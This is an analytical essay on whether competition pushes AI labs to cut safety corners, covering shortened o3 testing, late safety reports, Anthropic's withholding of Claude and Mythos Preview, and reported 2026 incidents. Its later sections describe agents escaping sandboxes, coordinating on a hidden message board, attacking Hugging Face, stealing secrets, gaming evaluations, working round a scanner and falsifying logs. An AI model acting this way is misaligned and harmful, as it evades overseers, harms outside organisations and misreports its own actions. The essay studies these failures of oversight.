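In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the company's testing (article reposted in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Some testers of o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, were given less than a week for their checks, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the matter blamed the shorter tests on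 competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story for *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson suggested that such descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

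Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeated the contrast between months and days, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", which includes retraining as well as testing. The figure of less than a week is how long some individual testers had with o3.

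A fairer comparison measures both testing periods from when outside testers became involved. For GPT-4, they became involved in August 2022, at most seven and a half months before release. Engadget's *OpenAI's next-generation o3 model will arrive early next year* reported that OpenAI announced o3 and opened it to safety researchers on 20 December 2024. OpenAI released the model just under four months later, on 16 April 2025. By this measure, the testing period shrank by about half at most, whereas a fall from six months to less than a week would be a reduction of more than 95 percent.

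Some testers still had very little time with the models. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that METR received an early version of o3 three weeks before release and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal more. METR had received an early version of GPT-4.5 only one week before its release in February 2025. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were still complaining in July 2026 that they had far less time than before.

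How many weeks the shorter tests gained depends on what a more careful OpenAI would have done:

- If it had given the most hurried testers three weeks, like METR, o3 would have come out about two weeks later.
- If it had allowed six months from the December announcement, the delay would have been about nine weeks.
- If it had given the most hurried testers six months with the version they received, the delay would have been about 25 weeks.

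In all three cases OpenAI would still have had a working o3 by December 2024. It also did not release the model as soon as it could. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to launch o3 shortly after the end of January. Lam (2025) reports in *OpenAI o3 Released* that those plans changed and that on 4 April Altman promised the model in "a couple of weeks". Some testers had less than a week to test it, even though the release came about two months later than planned.

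Testers can run out of time when a company keeps changing the model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff complained to the Financial Times that the company tested "checkpoints", versions saved before the model was finished, and then released something different. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. If so, the company could have given testers the checkpoints earlier without delaying the release. If the versions differed in important ways, the tests did not fully cover the model the public received.

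A careful developer can test early versions to avoid delaying the release much, as long as someone repeats the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders early checkpoints, including models with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI appears to have skipped some tests. It had promised to train versions of its models on dangerous subjects, such as virology, to find out how much they could help someone who wanted to misuse them. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for these tests. Skipping them saves a company resources as well as time, because they require outside experts, specially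 assembled data, engineers and computing power.

GPT-4 and o3 came from the same company, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the race selects careless companies. If competition led the company to shorten its tests, as the newspaper's sources believed, that is an example of the incentive effect.

Testing is especially likely to be cut short when a company fixes the launch date in advance, because the final tests come last and every earlier delay leaves less time for them. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a report that OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o in 2024 before its safety team had run its tests. This time pressure is a reason to expect companies to be less careful just before release than during training, even if outsiders could see both equally well.

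### Models released before their safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limitations and safety tests. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that week that Google's announcement did not mention safety. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the lack of a model card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits.

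Google published a model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a 2024 commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also promises separate reports on dangerous capabilities. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google does not publish technical reports for models it still considers experimental. But calling a model experimental does not change who can use it. The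 public, including anyone who wanted to misuse the model, could already use the preview in March.

If Google had waited for the model card, it would have released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, the same day that OpenAI released o3. Google's entire lead over o3 may therefore have come from publishing the card late. But Google may have finished its tests before March and been slow to write them up, in which case the public had less chance to check its work but the model was no less safe.

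OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 without any safety report, as Obsolete reported. According to Swan, the company said the model was not "cutting edge". That is a reasonable defence if a stronger model has already gone through the same tests, since a weaker one is unlikely to add a new danger. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and had still published no safety report when Swan wrote about it more than four months later. Swan gives no reply from xAI. Outsiders cannot tell how much time either company saved, because they do not know how much testing it did or how long a report would have taken.

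### Monitoring that OpenAI did not add

Precautions can also fail while a company is still testing a model. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article from September 2026, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

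Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

Better monitoring would have protected people before the release, but the executives were trying to release the models sooner. OpenAI already had the models, so skipping the monitoring did not help it get them any faster. A company in a hurry to release a model can therefore cause harm with it before release. Even if most corner-cutting speeds up release, that does not mean most of the danger begins with release.

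OpenAI may also have cut a corner that sped up training. In August 2026 it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. If it could have done this work before training began, omitting it then may have saved about two weeks of training time. OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the growing risks of more capable models, not as an admission of neglect, so two weeks is only a rough estimate.

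The New York Times also reported that independent researchers had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' conversations. Access to messages and code is different from access to a model's weights, but a company that protects one badly is more likely to protect the other badly too.

### Which cut corners outsiders hear about

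The cases differ in which date the company could bring forward:

| Case | What the company shortened or skipped | Time gained before release | Did the model exist sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Time for testing | Unknown | No |
| o3, 2025 | Time for testing | About 2, 9 or 25 weeks, depending on the comparison | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety report, published late | Up to 3 weeks | No |
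| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Safety report | Unknown | No |
| Grok 3, 2025 | Safety report | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's newest models, 2026 | Monitoring during tests | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's research environments, before August 2026 | Security and monitoring during training | Perhaps 2 weeks | Perhaps, by 2 weeks |

In six of the seven cases, the company could gain time only before release. But five of those six concern tests or reports that outsiders expect to accompany a launch. Anyone can notice that a model has come out without a safety report, and public commitments give critics a standard to judge the company by. Outside testers can also say how long they had to test a model. Critics noticed within days that Gemini's model card was missing, and the Financial Times reported on o3's short tests before OpenAI released the model.

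During training, outsiders usually have no launch date to watch and no report to expect, so they depend on employees who talk, companies that disclose their own failures, and accidents too large to hide. The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI became public only months later, after its models had attacked other organisations. Poor protection of weights could stay hidden even longer, since a thief can copy them without removing them.

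If, for illustration, outsiders eventually learn of 60 percent of the shortcuts that speed only release but 10 percent of those that speed training, then six known release shortcuts and one known training shortcut would suggest about ten of each. If outsiders learn of only 5 percent of the training shortcuts, the estimate becomes ten release shortcuts and 20 training shortcuts. With six known cases against one, release shortcuts would be the estimated majority if outsiders were less than six times as likely to learn of them as of training shortcuts.

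Counting cases also ignores how much time each one saves. A company that skipped the kind of work Anthropic postponed pre-training to do could gain six weeks in both races. Google could have gained half that in the release race by publishing its model card late. A few hidden decisions that each save six weeks could therefore save more time than many missing reports.

The known cases show that companies shorten tests and omit reports before release, and that this can save them weeks without getting them the trained model any sooner. The cases are too few, and too dependent on what outsiders can see, to show that companies cut corners mostly at this stage. Estimating how much of the corner-cutting happens before release would also require records of the precautions companies skip during training. Outside evaluators could collect those records if companies let them inspect training pipelines,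 as Amodei proposes.

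## Models trained first and released later: Claude in 2022, Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic has twice kept a model off the market that it thought was stronger than anything available there. The first was the original version of its chatbot, Claude, which was still private when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The second was Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which is unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic let about 50 organisations use it, and 16 days after the announcement OpenAI released a model that matched Mythos Preview's first result in a demanding test. A laboratory can therefore be early in the training race and late in the release race, although it is uncertain how early Anthropic was in either case.

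### Why Anthropic kept the first Claude private

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, according to the company's essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. For the same reason, it seldom published research that makes AI more capable and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do.

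Anthropic trained large models because it thought safety research needed them. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work on small models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to correct its own answers according to a written set of principles. Anthropic still acknowledged that such research might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude unreleased let the company do its research without adding to the pressure on others to release.

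Claude's place in the training race is hard to establish. In March 2023 the gap between Claude and public models was "smaller" but apparently not closed, and a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* inferred that Claude was still a bit ahead. But the strongest models were not public, and Anthropic could not compare Claude with models its rivals had not released. OpenAI already had GPT-4 by August 2022, and if GPT-4 was the better model from the start, Claude could have led for at most two to six months. Google also had a language model, LaMDA, that it had not yet turned into a public chatbot.

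Waiting to release Claude until the public already had something nearly as good made Anthropic unlikely to start a rush, but it also left the timing to whichever competitor was least willing to wait.

### ChatGPT and the rush that followed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. According to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, OpenAI's executives changed their minds in November 2022, partly because some feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They decided to update an older, unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3. Thirteen days later, on 30 November, OpenAI released it as ChatGPT.

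Inside Retail identifies the rival as Anthropic. It reports that rumours about Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that Sam Altman ordered his staff to produce one as fast as possible. If so, Claude affected the release race while it was still private. But OpenAI's executives were reacting to the prospect of a release, since Claude could not have upstaged OpenAI without being released.

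ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and Google reacted within weeks. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported that in December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to develop and release AI products. By January Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to an internal presentation described in Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. On 6 February it announced a test launch of its own chatbot, Bard, as Fortune (2023) reported.

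Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes this investment and the rush by large Chinese technology companies to build chatbots as reactions to ChatGPT. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, so its decision is weaker evidence of a sudden change than Google's.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence that the first release, not the first training, set off the rush. Google already had LaMDA, the model Bard ran on, and LaMDA had made news earlier in 2022 when a Google engineer called it sentient. But Google hurried out a chatbot only after a competitor's became popular. ChatGPT's release didn't reflect a recent win in the training race, since OpenAI had a stronger model and Anthropic probably did too.

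The laboratories had been competing long before ChatGPT's release. Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes how disputes among people worried about AI led them to found rival companies, and how each split pushed the companies to advance the technology faster. ChatGPT's release gave companies a reason to release products quickly, and AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says it probably pushed others to deploy. In that piece, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, worries that companies are releasing products before anyone fully understands how they behave or how people might misuse them.

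A popular release can also change what rivals train. Google's code red in late 2022 redirected research teams as well as product teams. Around the end of 2024, Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards models that reason step by step after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people familiar with the matter cited by Inside Retail.

If releasing Claude as soon as it was trained would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT did, Anthropic delayed that rush by six to nine months by keeping Claude private, the time from spring 2022 to ChatGPT's release on 30 November. The delay was probably shorter, because Anthropic would have needed some time to turn a research model into a product, and a little-known company's chatbot might not have caused the same alarm. If Inside Retail is right about the rumours, Claude's existence may also have brought ChatGPT's release forward,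 which would cancel part of the delay.

Anthropic gained several months of research on a large model. It lost the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, but it stayed in the training race. Four years later it had a model that was better at attacking computer networks than any competitor the British government had tested. That counts against a strong version of the selection argument, in which a laboratory that loses one release race falls behind for good.

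### Mythos Preview's first fifteen weeks

During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be very capable and worried that it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore reviewed an early version for 24 hours before giving staff widespread access on 24 February 2026. This was its first such review. It delayed internal use by about a day but did not change when Anthropic first had the model.

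Testing then showed how good the model was at finding and exploiting "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the public announcement on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

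Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Some had already been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. The first was that the skill used to find flaws for repair also helps attackers exploit them, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. The second was that the company lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything like Mythos Preview to everyone. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the case for restricting the model convincing and accepted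 that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

According to the system card, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic could have released the model without breaking those rules, so its restraint depended on its managers' judgment at the time. A rival therefore could not tell from the policy whether Anthropic would hold back its next model.

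| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it, with access for about 50 organisations | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 13 May | British tests show GPT-5.5 matching the April result | 78 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5, a model for general use | 105 |

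### The 32-step network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, independently checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Its hardest tests are "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

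The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

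The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

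The institute published new results on 13 May, a date that follows from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, which no model had managed before. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, the same score as Mythos Preview in April. These figures come from AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

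Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models precisely. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nine successes in total in the May tests of "The Last Ones". If those nine had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, one model would have beaten the other by at least three about 37 percent of the time. The two were almost level on a separate set of shorter tasks, where Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Mythos Preview's success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests that it was still ahead in May.

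### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and made it available through its API a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Judged by "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 had an ability that Anthropic had announced as too dangerous for general release. That ability was therefore generally available 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used it.

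Anthropic's lead in the training race was shorter than 58 days, because OpenAI had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If OpenAI's staff also used GPT-5.5 for six weeks before its release, they started on 12 March, 16 days after Anthropic's staff. If they used it for more than 58 days, OpenAI had its model first.

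OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so an ordinary customer may not have been able to get it to do everything it did for the institute. If so, comparable ability became generally available later than 23 April, or only to people who could get round the safeguards. Meanwhile, Anthropic stayed out of the release race but kept improving its model. By the time the institute showed that GPT-5.5 had caught up with the April version, Anthropic had trained a better one.

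OpenAI's earlier release also does not make it the careless developer. OpenAI may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that its safeguards were enough. Anthropic came second mainly because it decided not to release the model, not because its precautions took too long. A careful laboratory can lose the release race for either reason, but only slow precautions fit the selection argument's claim that careless developers win by saving time.

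In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. That is much longer than the 16 days one company took to catch up on one task in the test, but the prediction covers many companies and the model's general abilities.

The same announcement helps to estimate the value of the delay. In the eight weeks from 7 April to 2 June, Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. At a steady rate, they would have found just under 3,000 in the 16 days before GPT-5.5 came out, or more if the count includes the partners' earlier work. But users are protected only once someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the 16-day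 head start probably protected far fewer systems than the number of discoveries implies.

### What restricting access left exposed

Even a limited release can reach unauthorized users. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and went on using it regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity (Bloomberg, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that they had got in through one of its outside suppliers (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). As far as anyone has reported, they did not take the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

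The episode shows that an intruder has more ways in than there are approved organisations. Each partner and supplier adds staff, passwords and computers that an intruder could exploit. Anthropic required the about 150 organisations it added in June to meet its security standards before they joined.

Restricting outside access also did not reduce the dangers of internal use. Anthropic judged the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos Preview was not speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but with less confidence than for any previous model. If that conclusion was wrong, keeping the model inside the company did not help, because its staff were already using it in their research.

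Rivals' progress limited the benefit of withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Before 23 April, Anthropic's decision kept an ability from attackers who could not get it elsewhere. After that, they were denied only what they could not get from GPT-5.5. A laboratory can delay public misuse by withholding a model, but the length of the delay depends on when another laboratory releases one with the same ability.

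### Safety, money or scarce computing power

Anthropic says it made both decisions for safety reasons, but it may also have had other motives. With the first Claude, critics have focused on why the company eventually released it. In the comments on *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, another forum post about the 2023 essay, one reader thought releasing Claude publicly could only intensify the race, and asked Anthropic to say so openly if it needed the money. Another reader pointed out that a limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300 million.

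On this reading, Anthropic could afford to hold Claude back while investors paid its bills, but had to sell something when that money was at risk. The dates don't show whether this is right, because FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic would have released Claude in early 2023 whether it needed customers or was waiting for public models to catch up. If money was the reason, the pressure on careful laboratories comes less from losing weeks than from the cost of having no product.

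Holding back Mythos Preview also had commercial advantages. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and several of the launch partners were large companies that might become paying customers. Limiting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training their own on its answers. AISI's results make it implausible that Anthropic invented the danger for advertising, but they cannot show why it held the model back. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

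Anthropic may also have had too little computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Such a high price may mean that the model was expensive to run, although it may just reflect what customers would pay. But a company short only of computing power could have sold access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations for the software they maintained and restricted them to security work.

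The later models are better evidence. In June, Anthropic offered its next model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is for approved organisations. The American government then temporarily suspended access to both. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows the same division several versions later. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview, but is still only for vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. A shortage of computing power may have contributed to the decision in April, but it can't explain why Anthropic later sold the public a model with safeguards but not the same model without them.

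## Harm from unreleased models: the 2026 incidents at four laboratories

Withholding a model from the public stops strangers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while its laboratory trains, tests or uses it. AI agents are models that work through tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. DT Next reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers. In the most serious case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July.

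None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that an unreleased AI model can attack outsiders. They are weaker evidence that this would happen at a careful laboratory, because in most cases somebody had left a safeguard off, set up a test wrongly or misread a warning.

### A research result on a public website

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes trouble with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which require entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing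 code. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restrictions that should have prevented the upload, but this one spent an hour getting past them.

OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the contest. The damage was slight, but OpenAI's unreleased model had given everyone else a better training method, and a company in a training race would want to avoid that.

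The model also tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low in severity. That rating is generous, because in one of the missed cases the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

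OpenAI disclosed its pause of this internal use on 20 July, the day before its part in the Hugging Face attack became public, but it had restored access several weeks earlier. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives the disclosure date as the date of the pause. OpenAI argued that limited, monitored use had exposed failures that its tests had missed. That is a fair argument for internal use, but the Hugging Face attack came out of evaluations, which OpenAI was not monitoring as closely.

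### Agents leave notes for each other during training

The attack originated in training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried and failed to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and posted a request on an internal service that agents in other environments also used. Other agents found such requests and replied, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission.

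Training sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to read it, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. During the run, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common, so the danger was growing before there was a finished model to evaluate.

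OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the model Internal Model 1 and says the company never intended to release it. OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled security did not learn how serious this was |
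| 27 June | A security alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy use by agents had brought down the shared service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Staff stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

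Rebuilding the service wiped the message board. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the evaluations resuming and soon had a new board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI more or less agrees, acknowledging in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in its summary from the same day that they "should have".

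### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It tested Internal Model 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was selling a version of GPT-5.6 Sol by the time it published its report.

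METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent of the agents used the board and at most 3.5 percent joined the attack.

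Most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

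OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have been enough to prevent what happened, because the agents could already produce answers and were looking for something else.

Some agents read the board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and declined to join. Another agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". As in the unilateralist's curse, the refusals protected nobody, because the attack needed only some of the agents and the willing ones could share whatever they found.

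Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of source code. They also copied part of a private dataset into a public one. According to The Decoder's summary of a Bloomberg report, the agents did in a few hours what would have taken a skilled human weeks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

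The agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only after the alert of 19 July about their activity inside its systems, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. That was 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and eight days after they had first broken into Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face had by then found traces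 of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI says the attempts it observed never altered the logs its graders and monitors use.

METR's count of agents and messages is independent evidence, but OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings is not. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could redact confidential details, though METR says it noted any important omissions in its report. METR did not check OpenAI's own report.

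### A training run that did not stop automatically

By September OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions and made monitoring mandatory for all training runs in which its most capable models used tools. On 20 September an agent in one of these runs still bypassed the network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of the incident.

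The agent had to identify facts about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of part of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and asked a public chatbot about the capital of France. After the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent it 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and 4 asked for other ways to use the web.

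The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to end it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV Profit counts the two and a half hours from the alert itself, so the delay may have been slightly longer than it reported.

In August OpenAI had introduced a rule that staff must pause a run after a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was in that class, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows, though it was still much faster than in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed about three days after regaining internet access, so a response within a few hours would have stopped them in time.

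The first half of OpenAI's safety argument, that the model could not reach the live internet, turned out to be wrong. The training reward already penalised what the agent did, but a penalty makes a behaviour less common over many attempts and can't guarantee that a particular agent won't try it. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused work on its most capable models.

### Mistakes in outside tests, and the other three laboratories

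A laboratory can also have an incident because of someone else's mistake. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two such cases on 4 August, both in tests of hacking ability run by outside organisations.

The first incident involved Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular asked models to attack a made-up target and told them that they had no internet access, but it had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the target's name matched a real web address. A model broke into the real website without having to escape the test environment, apparently taking the site for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment.

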